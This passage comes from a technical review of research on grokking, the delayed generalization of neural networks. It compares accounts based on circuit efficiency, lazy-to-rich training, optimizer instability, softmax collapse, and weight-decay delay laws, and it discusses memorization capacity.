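They go further and claim a counterexample to efficiency. A network with one hidden layer, trained on 90% of the sums modulo 23 with squared-error loss and no weight decay, grokked while its parameter norm rose. Like the runs of Singh and colleagues, this shows that grokking doesn't require a falling norm. It is weaker evidence about efficiency, because nothing in such a run pushes the network toward the lowest-norm version of either solution. The norms it reaches therefore don't show which solution can be implemented with smaller parameters.

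The transformer trained with AdamW departed from its linear approximation early but still grokked late. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the lazy-to-rich transition is sufficient for delayed generalization but not necessary.

### A proof with two phases

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved a theorem that formalizes a similar account. Like the efficiency formula, the theorem assumes a network in which scaling up all the weights by the same factor only scales up the output. It also assumes that the initial weights are larger than usual by a large factor A, and that weight decay has a small strength λ.

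At first the weights shrink roughly as A × e^(−λt) while their direction barely changes. Because they are so large, a slight change of direction is enough to fit the training data, so the network stays lazy. This ends when A × e^(−λt) has fallen to about 1, which happens at

t = (1/λ) × log A

The proof shows that at any fixed fraction of this time below 1, the network is still the best classifier that its initial features allow. Slightly after this time, the network approaches a solution with the largest margin, which is the right answer's lead on the hardest training example at a given parameter norm. The switch is sharp because it is short compared with the training time before it.

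The late phase is largely consistent with efficiency theory, because a solution that reaches a required logit lead with the smallest norm is efficient in almost exactly the sense Varma and colleagues use. They had to assume that the generalizing circuit starts slowly, and the early phase explains why it does, at least in networks with large initial weights.

The theorem allows either phase to be the one that generalizes. Lyu and colleagues used it to construct a case of "misgrokking", in which a network reaches perfect training and test accuracy, then suddenly loses much of its test accuracy after much more training. They trained a simple two-layer network on two kinds of data. The network grokked when a rule using only three of the inputs separated the classes, and misgrokked when the classes were separable by a wide margin in the ordinary geometric sense. Unlike ungrokking, which requires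 removing training data, misgrokking happens on a fixed dataset. The researchers predicted misgrokking from the theory before running the experiment, so this evidence gets the second grade, though they chose the data to produce the effect.

However, the proof needs weight decay above zero. In a separate experiment, Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer network without weight decay on 40% of the sums modulo 97, and it still generalized perfectly in the end, but gradually. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) likewise interprets weight decay as triggering or accelerating the move to rich training. In these accounts, weight decay makes the switch earlier and sharper, but a network can generalize without it.

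### Instability in the optimizer

The earliest rival account concerns the Adam optimizer. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) repeated the division experiment of Power and colleagues without weight decay. Training accuracy was high by about step 300, but test accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000. In between, the norm of the last layer went through cycles, which the researchers call slingshots. In each cycle, the norm grew rapidly while the features hardly changed, then the training loss spiked, the growth stopped and the features changed quickly. Test accuracy typically jumped when the loss spiked.

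Thilak and colleagues base their explanation on how Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, plus a small constant ε that prevents division by zero. Once the training loss is tiny, the gradients are tiny too, so dividing by them produces steps that are large for the shape of the loss surface. For a simplified version of Adam on a bowl-shaped loss, they show that convergence is guaranteed if the curvature is below 2ε/(learning rate). With their settings (ε = 10⁻⁸ and a learning rate of 0.001), that limit is 0.00002, compared with 2,000 for plain gradient descent. They suggest that the weights grow until the curvature is too high, and the next steps then move the network far from its current weights.

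This predicts that a larger ε will eliminate slingshots, and it did. Grokking came later as ε increased, and with ε = 10⁻⁵ there were no slingshots and no generalization within 500,000 steps. ε plays no role in efficiency theory. But a larger ε also shrinks every step when gradients are tiny, so the experiment can't separate this effect from the loss of slingshots. Prieto and colleagues later found that the smaller steps alone could stop learning.

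Slingshots can't be the general cause either. Thilak and colleagues never saw them with plain gradient descent, but Kumar and colleagues produced grokking with it. Varma and colleagues saw no slingshots in most of their runs. Slingshots remain a plausible way for Adam to leave a memorizing solution when nothing else moves it away.

### Updates that only raise confidence

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that without weight decay, rounding errors often halt training.

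Computers store numbers with limited precision, so in the common 32-bit format, adding anything smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. Softmax adds up e raised to each logit. Once the right answer's logit leads the others by about 16, rounding removes their contributions from the sum. The computed probability of the right answer is then exactly 1, its loss is exactly 0, and the gradient through its logit vanishes. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. The wrong answers' logits can still receive small gradients, but these aren't enough to keep the network generalizing. When the researchers removed the right answers' gradients from epoch 6,000 onward in a network that was partway through generalizing, it stopped generalizing.

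The logits get this large because of what the researchers call naive loss minimization. Once training accuracy is 100%, multiplying all logits by the same constant lowers the loss without changing any answers, and in many networks, enlarging all the weights together scales the logits this way. After this point, updates in the researchers' networks mostly increased confidence. They were closely aligned with the direction that enlarges the weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers (1 would mean an identical direction).

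They tested the two parts of this account separately, mostly on arithmetic modulo 113 and always without weight decay. Their standard network, which had two hidden layers of 200 neurons, stayed at chance accuracy on unseen sums after training on 40% of the table.

| Change to training | Result |
|---|---|
| 64-bit instead of 32-bit softmax | Collapse came later; test accuracy ended higher on larger datasets but stayed at chance with 40% of the sums |
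| StableMax, which grows linearly with a positive logit instead of exponentially | The network grokked, and its parameter norm rose |
| A penalty on the size of the logits | The network grokked |
| Label smoothing, which trains toward less than full confidence | No collapse, but incomplete generalization |
| ⊥Grad, which removes the part of each update that points along the weights | Training and test accuracy rose almost together |

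StableMax also produced grokking on a sparse parity task and on 200 handwritten digits. Singh and colleagues later used it in their experiments. The weights of the network that learned addition were concentrated on a few frequencies, as in the networks of Nanda and colleagues, though the researchers who introduced StableMax call this comparison superficial. A transformer trained on subtraction with ⊥Grad and plain gradient descent reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations. In a separate test on addition, the AdamW version of ⊥Grad was faster than the best strength of weight decay they tried.

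These experiments manipulated the proposed cause, and the hypothesis predicted the direction of their effects, so they are stronger evidence than a fit to existing curves. They also suggest that when Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without regularization, softmax collapse may have stopped the network from learning before the competition between the memorizing and generalizing solutions was over. Efficiency theory makes no predictions about numerical precision.

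The results of Prieto and colleagues also limit how widely the lazy-to-rich account applies. Squared-error loss has a fixed target for each output, so a network can't keep lowering it by enlarging the logits. This could explain why the networks of Kumar and colleagues grokked without regularization. When Prieto and colleagues used deeper networks or cross-entropy loss, no value of the output constant produced grokking without regularization. However, the two-layer network of Lyu and colleagues did generalize with cross-entropy loss. Vanishing gradients might also explain slingshots, by making Adam's next step large enough to carry the network out of the collapsed state, but Prieto and colleagues present this as an open question.

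These results fit efficiency theory better than they first appear to. ⊥Grad takes steps at right angles to the weights, which change the norm only slightly. In a network where enlarging all the weights just enlarges the logits, it can therefore lower the loss mainly by finding a more efficient circuit, one that gives the correct logit a larger lead from a similar norm. The experiment removes weight decay but keeps nearly the same preference for efficient circuits that the theory attributes to it.

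### Traps, noise and glass

Two accounts from 2026 use an idea from statistical physics, that a system can remain for a long time in a metastable state, which is stable against small disturbances but isn't the best available. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) studies a three-layer linear network with 170 weights, which can compute only weighted sums of its inputs. Each feature of the data that the network learns has a strength s, and L2 regularization adds a penalty proportional to s^(2/3). The benefit of a weakly learned feature is proportional to s, which grows much more slowly near zero. At s = 0.001, for example, s^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times s. The first steps toward learning a feature therefore raise the loss, so a network that has not yet learned it is at a local minimum.

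Random sampling of the training data provides the push. If T is the strength of this noise, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the number of examples per step, the expected escape time τ follows

log τ = constant + (barrier height)/T

A network that started from random weights learned a task's two features in about 10 epochs. One that started in a trap, with only one feature learned, stayed there for about 5,500 epochs before suddenly learning the second. Across five learning rates, the escape times fitted the formula closely (R² = 0.991). But the fit implied a barrier height of 0.15, about fifty times the lowest barrier calculated from the loss. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the difference to the many other directions in weight space, but they don't independently calculate how large it should be.

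The most provocative run used only 25 training examples. Training error settled below test error for about 1,500 epochs, then test error dropped until the two were nearly equal. The network could not have memorized the examples, because it is linear and the targets contain random noise. Test error can therefore fall late and abruptly even when there is no memorizing solution.

The experiment is less convincing as an explanation of ordinary grokking. The network started in the trap, and training error never reached zero. L2 regularization created the trap, so the experiment does not explain grokking without weight decay. The stated batch size was 64, but the dataset had only 25 examples. Unless batches repeated examples, every step used the whole dataset and had no sampling noise to drive the escape.

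Unlike efficiency theory, the theory predicts that grokking proceeds in stages when there are several features to learn, that the delay is longer in deeper networks, and that the logarithm of the delay grows in proportion to batch size divided by learning rate. It also implies that stronger regularization should lengthen the delay, because it raises the barrier. This already looks doubtful outside the linear network, since Lyu and colleagues found that stronger regularization shortened the delay in modular addition until it became too strong for the network to fit the data.

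Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, dispute that a barrier separates memorizing from generalizing solutions. They build on earlier work by some of the same researchers that estimated entropy, here a measure of how many weight settings give a particular training loss and test accuracy. Generalizing settings far outnumbered memorizing ones, and neither a rise in loss nor a shortage of settings separated the two. On this view, a memorizing network resembles glass, which cools so fast that it freezes in a disordered state even though better states are plentiful and reachable.

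Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on x² + y modulo 67. By the time it had memorized the training data, its weights were moving about a hundredth as much as at the start, and copies given small random disturbances stayed on nearly the same path. Whenever the path of the weights became too straight, they disrupted the network by swapping randomly chosen pairs of weights within a layer. Without weight decay, the disrupted network generalized after about 650 epochs, compared with about 3,000 for AdamW with weight decay. Adding large random noise to the weights had a similar effect.

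Swapping two weights doesn't change the parameter norm, so the benefit can't come from directly shrinking the weights. The benefit fits the findings of Prieto and colleagues, since damaging a network that answers with near certainty raises its loss and restores the gradients. Competing circuits could also explain it if the swaps damage stored answers more than computed ones. Tracking Nanda and colleagues' restricted and excluded loss after each swap would show whether they do.

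### Whether anything is competing

Competition in the strict sense requires two circuits that coexist in the network and can each produce the training answers, with one growing at the other's expense. The late rise in test accuracy is not evidence of competition, because it can occur without two such circuits. In the lazy-to-rich account, a single set of features changes, and in Ersoy and Wiesner's linear network, the delay occurs without a memorizing circuit. They suggest that the name grokking may cover several mechanisms.

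The evidence for competition is better for modular addition with weight decay. Nanda and colleagues measured the generalizing circuit growing while the network still relied on memorized answers, and ungrokking experiments showed that changing only the amount of data can reverse the outcome. The rival accounts mostly explain why the switch takes so long or fails to happen, and they are compatible with competition between two circuits. Kumar and colleagues accept, in their own terms, two of the three ingredients proposed by Varma and colleagues, and reject only the claim that efficiency drives the switch. On Kumar and colleagues' polynomial task, however, one solution may develop into another, in which case "competition" is only a metaphor.

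### Another effect in addition to weight decay

To explain grokking without weight decay, Varma and colleagues propose that at least one other effect also favors the generalizing circuit, and that the speed of the switch depends on the sum of this effect and weight decay. Grokking would then slow down as weight decay weakens but still occur at zero. As stated in 2023, this proposal was a way to keep the theory after an awkward result. The researchers named one candidate for the other effect, the implicit regularization of gradient descent (its tendency to favor some solutions without any explicit penalty), but reported no test of it.

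"Sum" can nevertheless be taken literally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network takes 10,000 steps to switch at a weight decay of 1 and 18,000 at 0.5. If speed is one over the number of steps and rises linearly with weight decay, extrapolating to zero weight decay gives a switch after 90,000 steps. That would be a forecast of the third grade. The network would need enough numerical precision to avoid softmax collapse, and the range of weight decay would have to exclude strengths that prevent it from fitting the data.

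A second test uses the best-understood candidate for the missing effect. In networks like those in Lyu and colleagues' theorem, gradient descent on cross-entropy loss provably increases the margin relative to the parameter norm over time, even without weight decay. If this is the effect, training again favors efficiency, and the critical dataset size should be about the same as with weight decay. A grokked network trained further without weight decay should therefore ungrok on subsets of roughly the same size, 800 to 1,000 sums modulo 113. However, Thilak and colleagues cite a result for linear classifiers in which the margin improves only at a rate of 1/log t after t steps, so a network that failed to ungrok might just need more time. ⊥Grad could shorten the wait, and a network that then kept generalizing from 500 sums would be strong evidence against the reply.

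Neither test would apply to Kumar and colleagues' squared-error experiments, because the margin proofs concern losses that keep falling as the logits grow. For those networks, the reply has to rely on some other effect. Until someone specifies that effect and measures which solutions it favors, the reply shields the theory from these results without explaining them.

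## How long the delay lasts

Circuit efficiency determines which solution training should end with, but it contains no rate, so it can't predict how many steps the switch will take. Most attempts to predict the delay start from how fast weight decay shrinks the weights. If a network generalizes only once its parameter norm has fallen far enough, the delay is roughly the time the norm takes to fall that far.

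### Weights that start too large

*Omnigrok* held a network's parameter norm at a series of fixed values, trained only the direction of the weights, and recorded the training and test losses at each value. Plotted against the norm, the training loss was L-shaped, high at norms too small to fit the data and near zero at all larger ones. The test loss was U-shaped, with its minimum in a band of intermediate norms. A network that starts above this band quickly finds a memorizing solution nearby. The training loss is then flat, so only weight decay or some other regularizing effect moves the network down toward the band.

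On this account, grokking is rare in ordinary training because standard initial weights are already small enough. The researchers therefore tried to produce it by multiplying the initial weights by a constant and cutting the training set. With 1,000 handwritten digits instead of 60,000, test accuracy rose long after training accuracy. With 1,000 film reviews and initial weights six times the usual size, the network fitted the training data within 100 steps and began to generalize around step 1,000, though less sharply than in arithmetic tasks. A network predicting a property of molecules also generalized late when its initial weights were three times too large. That run had no weight decay, so something else must have caused the late generalization.

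A transformer learning modular addition shows the delay even when its weights start at a standard norm. The norm grows during memorization and later falls below its starting value as the network generalizes. When the researchers held the norm constant at 0.8 times the standard starting value, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

The account also predicts that halving weight decay should double the time to generalize. In the transformer, this held over roughly two orders of magnitude. In the digit network, it held only for weight decay between about 0.1 and 1, and with weaker decay the network generalized sooner than predicted. The researchers derived the relationship before running these sweeps, so the transformer result is a successful prediction. It comes close to the third grade because one measured delay is enough to forecast the others.

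### Moving along the zero-loss set

The argument assumes that after memorization, the training loss no longer determines the direction in which the weights move. Musat (2025) proved a precise version of this for squared-error loss in *The Geometry of Grokking*. When a network has more weights than its training data can determine, a continuous set of weight settings gives zero training loss. Near this set, the gradient of the loss is almost perpendicular to it. The loss therefore keeps the network close to the set, while weight decay moves the network along it. In the limit of a very small learning rate and very weak weight decay, this movement follows whichever direction along the set reduces the weight norm fastest.

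Musat's smallest example is a model with two weights, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, that learns addition from the single sum 1 + 1 = 2. Its training loss is zero anywhere on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. The weights start at (−1, 1), and training raises both equally until they arrive near (0, 2) in about 10 steps. There the model gets its training example right but answers 2 when given 3 + 1. Weight decay then moves the weights along the line to about (1, 1), the point on it with the smallest norm, where the model can add any two numbers.

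The timing follows from writing the weights on this line as (1 − d, 1 + d). The training example doesn't constrain d, so only weight decay changes it. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step multiplies d by (1 − ηλ), and after t steps d has shrunk by a factor of about e^(−ηλt). To fall from 1 to 0.1 it needs

t = ln(10) / (ηλ)

or about 2,300 steps if ηλ is 0.001. Applying the same reasoning to the whole network gives a general delay law. If weight decay shrinks the norm from N_mem at memorization to N_gen, the norm at which the network generalizes, then

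delay ≈ ln(N_mem / N_gen) / (ηλ)

With ηλ = 0.001, a network needs about 690 steps if its norm must halve and about 1,390 if its norm must fall to a quarter. Halving either the learning rate η or the weight decay λ doubles both figures.

Going from the example to the general law involves an approximation, however. In the example, the norm falls only from 2 to 1.41, for which the law gives about 350 steps instead of 2,300. Weight decay can shrink only the part of the weights that the training data leave free, because the loss keeps the rest from shrinking. The law should therefore be most accurate when most of the norm at memorization lies in the free directions.

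*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* contains a similar theorem, in which the slow movement along the set begins at a time of order 1/λ. The theorem excludes classification tasks in which the network can separate the classes perfectly, because the weights would grow forever without weight decay. It therefore excludes modular addition with cross-entropy loss, the best-studied case of grokking. The theorem also does not imply that test loss improves, which happens only if solutions with smaller norms generalize better. Musat tested modular addition with squared-error loss and found that the weight updates matched the norm-minimizing direction most closely while the networks were grokking.

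Both theorems support efficiency theory's claim that training favors the more efficient solution in the long run, but only locally. A network that reduces its norm after memorizing can stop at a local minimum even when a more efficient solution exists elsewhere.

### A proved delay in linear regression

In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved bounds on the delay for ridge regression, which fits a linear model with squared-error loss and L2 regularization. The model has m weights and is trained on n examples, with m much larger than n. The examples constrain at most n directions in the space of weights. In the other directions, the random initial weights remain and worsen predictions on new inputs until weight decay removes them.

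The proof limits the delay from both ends. The number of steps needed to fit the training data has an upper bound that doesn't depend on weight decay, and the number needed to generalize has a lower bound proportional to 1/(ηλ). For normally distributed inputs the lower bound is

ln((m − n)ν² / (8mε)) / (2.02ηλ)

where ν² is the variance of the initial weights and ε is the error that counts as success. In the default experiment, m = 1,000, n = 100, ν² = 1, ε = 0.01, η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, which gives about 12,000 steps. The matching formula for fitting the training data gives at most about 1,500. Halving weight decay would raise the first number to 24,000 and leave the second unchanged. Enlarging the initial weights lengthens the delay too, but only logarithmically. In experiments the measured times changed with each setting much as the bounds do.

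The firmest result about the delay is also the narrowest, because it concerns a linear model with fixed features. Such a model has no circuits that could compete and can't switch from lazy to rich training. Its delay comes entirely from the slowness of weight decay. Xu and colleagues also trained both layers of a small nonlinear network and found that the delay depended on each setting in qualitatively the same way. But the target was the zero function, which a network can learn by shrinking every weight to zero, so the test favored weight decay.

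### Holding the norm in place

Even if the norm falls before a network generalizes, the fall could be a side effect of whatever determines how long the delay lasts. One research group tested this in two 2026 preprints by intervening on the norm.

In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) waited until a transformer had memorized its training data and then either froze the weight norm or removed weight decay. None of the six altered runs grokked, while all three unaltered ones did. In the altered runs, the weights turned about 12° from their direction at memorization, compared with about 47° in runs that grokked.

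Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, instead held the norm at a chosen value throughout training. They first let fully connected networks learn addition modulo 59 undisturbed. Test accuracy reached 90% at a norm between 54.8 and 56.4, whether the networks had trained on 30% or 65% of the sums. This looks like a threshold that the norm must cross. But when the researchers held the norm at values from 15% below this usual level to 15% above it, the networks grokked at every one of them. What changed was the time:

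time to grok ∝ e^(7.5ρ)

where ρ is the held norm divided by the usual one. Each extra 10% of norm thus roughly doubled the time. Rescaling the weights just once had little effect, because the optimizer soon restored the norm.

The six runs that never grokked are compatible with these results. A norm frozen at memorization is well above the usual level, so those runs may have ended too soon. Truong, Doan and colleagues interpret apparent prevention this way, though they also found that the delay grows more slowly than the formula predicts once the norm is more than about 25% above the usual level.

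An exponential effect would also explain why the norm at grokking looks like a threshold. If generalization doubles in speed with every 10% drop in norm, a network with a falling norm makes little progress until late, then finishes within a narrow range of norms. Stronger weight decay should lower the norm further before the network finishes, and the norm at grokking was indeed 63 with a weight decay of 0.3 and 49 with a weight decay of 3. A tenfold change in learning rate, which should speed up both the fall in norm and generalization, left the norm at grokking almost unchanged.

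The effect depends on the architecture and the task. In an attention-based model the exponent was about 15, so the same 10% change in norm multiplied the time by 4.5. Layer normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals and so makes the overall size of many weights irrelevant, changed the effect. On sparse parity, holding the norm above its usual level didn't reliably produce the same delay. The researchers conclude that the norm controls the timing only where it sets the scale of the network's outputs. That conclusion is compatible with the results of Prieto and Singh and their colleagues, whose networks grokked while their norms were rising.

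### Forecasting individual runs

The first-passage paper also turns the delay law into a forecast:

delay ≈ ln(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ)

V is the squared norm, V* is its value when the network generalizes, and κ corrects for AdamW. For plain gradient descent with weight decay, κ would be 1. The measured value in one-layer transformers was 0.24, so their squared norm fell about four times more slowly than it would with κ = 1. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, an earlier preprint by some of the same researchers, describes AdamW as shrinking the norm at least as fast as plain gradient descent. The group has not explained the discrepancy.

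Truong, Truong and colleagues estimated κ and V* from a single combination of learning rate, weight decay and modulus. They then forecast the delay in 26 runs with other combinations, where the longest delay was 41 times the shortest. The average error was 17.7%, about as large as the variation between random seeds, so the law clearly meets the third grade. The error rose to 23.3% over 46 runs that included another architecture and other tasks. κ ranged from 0.175 to 0.37 across four architectures, so using one architecture's value could put the forecast for another off by half. The law hasn't reached the fourth grade, which requires constants that carry over to a new architecture or task.

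The forecasts mainly test the dependence on ηλ. Within one architecture the ratio V*/V_mem was fairly stable, so its logarithm contributed little to the differences between runs. A direct fit of the delays to the logarithm of the norm ratio explained only 8% of the variation. But *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* reports a correlation of 0.91 for the same relationship across its 293 runs, so the logarithm remains the least certain part of the law.

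The earlier preprint also contains a proof that a delay can occur only if the memorizing solution has the larger norm. The supporting evidence is 15 runs on sparse parity in which the norm rose and test accuracy didn't lag behind training accuracy. But the proof depends on assumptions that don't hold for many networks, and Merrill and colleagues observed grokking on sparse parity.

### A power law from 384 configurations

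*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* starts from measurements instead of a mechanism. The study covers 384 combinations of settings for networks with two hidden layers, trained on addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. It varies width, learning rate, weight decay and the share of the table used for training. Of the 356 runs that finished without diverging, 297 exceeded 95% test accuracy within 150,000 steps, and the time they took fits

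time ∝ width^(−0.27) × data^(−2.04) × (learning rate)^(−0.50) × (weight decay)^(−0.64)

with R² = 0.732, meaning that the formula accounts for about 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time. Doubling the data divides the time by 2^2.04, or about 4.1. A network that needed 12,000 steps with 30% of the table should need about 2,900 with 60%. Doubling weight decay divides the time by about 1.6, and doubling width by only 1.2.

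The exponents for learning rate and weight decay are well short of the −1 that the delay law predicts.

| Source | Learning rate | Weight decay | Test of the law | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Omnigrok* | Not tested | −1 over a limited range | Sweeps of weight decay | ICLR 2023 |
| Xu and colleagues | −1, proved bound | −1, proved bound | Experiments compared with the bounds | ICML 2026 |
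| *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* | −1 (R² = 0.92) | −1 (R² = 0.97) | Forecasts at memorization, 34.6% average error | Preprint |
| Truong, Truong and colleagues | −1.02 | −1.26 | 26 held-out runs, 17.7% average error | Preprint |
| *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* | −0.50 | −0.64 | Held-out levels of each setting, typically wrong by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 | Listed at ICML 2026 |

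Musat's paper and the study that held the norm in place are also preprints.

Part of the gap probably arises because the power law predicts the step at which a network generalizes, counted from the start of training. That count includes the time spent memorizing, which weight decay does little to shorten. Some runs had almost no delay between memorization and generalization, with the shortest lasting 100 steps. The fit also leaves out the 59 runs that didn't generalize in time. These were concentrated at weak weight decay, so leaving them out makes generalization under weak decay look faster than it is.

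The same time limit also casts doubt on the study's conjecture that below a weight decay of about 1, the memorizing solution is stable and generalization is suppressed however long training lasts. One configuration with a weight decay of 0.1 generalized with all five seeds, after about 13,000 steps on average. Under the delay law, lowering weight decay from 1 to 0.1 makes the delay ten times longer, so a fixed limit would stop many such runs before they generalized.

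### When data are scarce

Earlier work described the delay as growing super-exponentially as the training data shrink, so that each further cut multiplies it by more than the last. A power law implies much slower growth. In Power and colleagues' permutation task, training on 25% of the table instead of 30% makes the median time to generalize five to eight times as long at their reported rate, while the power law predicts an increase of only 45%.

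The disagreement is even larger for addition modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues' main network grokked after about 10,000 epochs when trained on 30% of the sums. Extrapolated from that result, the power law predicts about 65,000 epochs for 12% of the sums. Varma and colleagues trained nearly the same network on 12%, and one of their runs took about 18 million epochs, nearly 300 times the prediction. That is a single run with a long plateau, but differences between seeds are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

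The ranges tested explain most of this. The 384 configurations trained on between 30% and 97% of the table, whereas the steep growth appears at 30% and below. Even within that range, the power law was least accurate at predicting a data level left out of the fit (R² = 0.67). It is best treated as a description of networks with plenty of data. It also gives a finite time for every dataset, however small, while efficiency theory predicts that training never settles on the generalizing solution below the critical dataset size. A formula covering both ranges would have to go to infinity at that size, and none of the laws listed in the table does.

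### Networks with the same weight decay and different delays

The laws above also cover little of the network's design. In another preprint, Manir and Rupa varied the depth, architecture and activation function (the operation each neuron applies to its input) of networks learning modular addition.

In Manir and Rupa's experiments, grokking at first appeared to vary irregularly with depth. Most of the two-layer networks grokked, but none of the five four-layer ones did within 400,000 steps. Three of five eight-layer networks grokked, with an average delay of 33,000 steps, helped by layer normalization and by shortcuts that carry signals past each layer. Elsewhere in the study, however, all five runs of a wider four-layer network grokked, with an average delay of 45,600 steps. That network had three times the learning rate and a quarter of the weight decay, so ηλ was only slightly lower. Manir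 and Rupa attribute the earlier four-layer failure in one place to an entrenched memorizing solution and in another to weight decay too strong for the network to memorize at all. The second explanation is more likely, because they list no memorization time for any of the five failed runs. If those networks never fit their training data, a delay law doesn't apply to them.

Architecture affected the delay less than an early comparison suggested. In that comparison, a transformer took 2.18 times as long to grok as a fully connected network, but the ratio fell to 1.11 after the settings were corrected. The corrected settings were described as matched, but each network had its own optimizer and weight decay strength. The result therefore shows that well-tuned versions of the two networks take about equally long to grok, but it doesn't show how they would compare under identical training.

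The effect of the activation function is the hardest for the delay law to explain. With the same width, learning rate and weight decay, four-layer networks grokked after an average delay of 45,600 steps with GELU and 196,800 with ReLU. In a further experiment by Manir and Rupa, described by Truong, Doan and colleagues, ReLU and GELU networks grokked at the same norm even though their delays differed by a factor of 6.9. If learning rate and weight decay were also the same, the law could explain this only by a difference in norm at memorization. If the GELU network's norm had to halve, the ReLU network's norm would have to fall by a factor of 2^6.9, or about 120. It is much more likely that the norm fell more slowly in the ReLU network, because the training loss was still counteracting weight decay.

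## How large a model must be before it memorizes first

The delay laws start from a network that has already memorized its training data. Small networks often skip this stage. Some never fit the data, and others learn the rule before they have time to store the examples. Networks memorize first only above a certain size, and several researchers have tried to work out what determines that size.

### A map of model size and data size

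Huang and colleagues combined two curves, both based on addition modulo 113. The first is the critical dataset size, which fell as their networks became wider. The second is memorization capacity, the number of examples a network can store, which rose with width. They measured capacity by giving random labels to all 12,769 sums and checking how many a network could learn. The curves cross, dividing the map of network width and dataset size into four regions.

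| Amount of training data | What the network does |
|---|---|
| More than it can store | Memorizes some examples, then generalizes while training accuracy is still rising ("progression") |
| Less than it can store, but above the critical size | Memorizes everything, then groks |
| Less than it can store and below the critical size | Memorizes everything and stays there |
| Close to the critical size | Ends with middling test accuracy (semi-grokking) |

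Progression needs a different explanation from grokking. A network of width 8 can't store 3,000 sums, so its training loss stays well above zero, and the remaining loss pushes it toward learning the rule. Huang and colleagues attribute grokking to a preference for small weights. Consistent with this difference, the parameter norm rose during progression and fell during grokking. However, progression appeared in only some of the five runs they show.

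The map also predicts how test accuracy should change with width. If data are plentiful, widening the network takes it straight from progression to grokking, so accuracy should only rise. If data are scarce, the network passes through pure memorization in between, and accuracy should rise, fall and rise again. With 2,600 sums, accuracy did fall to zero at widths between 24 and 40, then recovered in wider networks. With 3,000 sums, it dipped less, between widths 28 and 36, and with 4,000 or 5,000 it did not dip.

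Huang and colleagues switched to a harder task, (a + b)² modulo 113. This should raise the critical dataset size without changing how many examples a network can store, which should deepen the dip. With 3,000 examples, accuracy now fell to zero at width 24. Both results get the second grade because the researchers predicted the direction before each experiment. The harder task is a cleaner test because the earlier one partly repeated combinations of width and data that the researchers had used to draw the map.

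Another experiment fits the map less well. The researchers mixed 3,000 sums with between 3,000 and 6,000 subtractions that had random labels. A network had to be about 1,570 times larger to generalize on the sums than without the subtractions. They suggest that it needs enough capacity to memorize the random answers and still learn the rule. But doubling the number of random answers hardly changed the required size, which is hard to explain if capacity is the reason.

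### When larger models need more data

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, found the opposite relationship between model size and data. They define the critical data size as the smallest number of examples n at which a network that fits its training data also reaches a chosen test accuracy ε:

critical data size = min { n : average test accuracy ≥ ε }

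This threshold depends on the chosen accuracy and on anything that affects training. Despite the similar name, it differs from the critical dataset size in efficiency theory, which is based on comparing the efficiency of two circuits.

One hypothesis predicts that a model will only memorize when its dataset is well below a critical size, grok when the dataset is close to that size, and memorize and generalize at the same time when it is well above it. Modular addition followed this pattern. A one-layer transformer memorized about 2,000 sums within 500 steps but took about 3,500 steps to generalize. With much more data, it did both in about 500 steps.

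To look for the same pattern in language, they trained small transformers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, multiplying the initial weights by 10 as in *Omnigrok*. Test accuracy stayed at chance for about 350,000 steps and then jumped to 87%. But the threshold was much less sharp than in arithmetic. On a larger collection of business reviews, training on a tenth of the data lowered test accuracy by only about 5%.

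Zhu and colleagues then varied the width from 16 to 256 on the film reviews, using between 10% and 100% of about 21,000 training examples. Wider networks needed more data to reach 80% test accuracy, whereas in Huang and colleagues' experiments they had needed less. The difference in tasks may matter, since no exact rule separates good reviews from bad ones, but the enlarged initial weights may matter even more. A wider network starts with more oversized weights, and weight decay has to shrink them before the network can generalize. Zhu and colleagues contrast their result with ordinary language-model training, in which larger models need less data to reach the same loss. Their experiment shows that the effect of size can reverse with the training set-up, but it doesn't isolate the cause.

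### Measuring capacity in bits

According to Huang and colleagues' map, a network given plenty of data should memorize first once it is large enough to store all of its training data. Testing this requires measuring the dataset's content and the network's capacity in the same unit. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measure both in bits in *How much do language models memorize?*

Specifying one of V equally likely labels takes log₂ V bits. If a trained network gives the right label a probability of q, then specifying the label with the network's help takes only −log₂ q bits. The saving is the information that the network has stored about that example, and adding up the savings gives

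stored bits = sum over examples of (log₂ V + log₂ q)

A network saves no bits on a label if it gives all V possible labels equal probability, and log₂ V bits if it gives the correct label probability 1. Random data contain no rule to learn, so any saving comes from memorization. A network's capacity is the largest total saving it reaches on random datasets of any size.

Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. The total information the models stored rose with dataset size, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

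All these figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the weights that store the most. They also depend on how long training lasts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to pretrained language models. It got readings of zero on some of its largest datasets because the adapters had not fully learned any sequence within 16,000 steps.

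Morris and colleagues also trained on real text, and found that for larger datasets, test loss began to improve only when the data exceeded the network's capacity. They suggest that a network that can't store any more examples separately has to store what the examples share. If so, a network with enough capacity to store each example should memorize.

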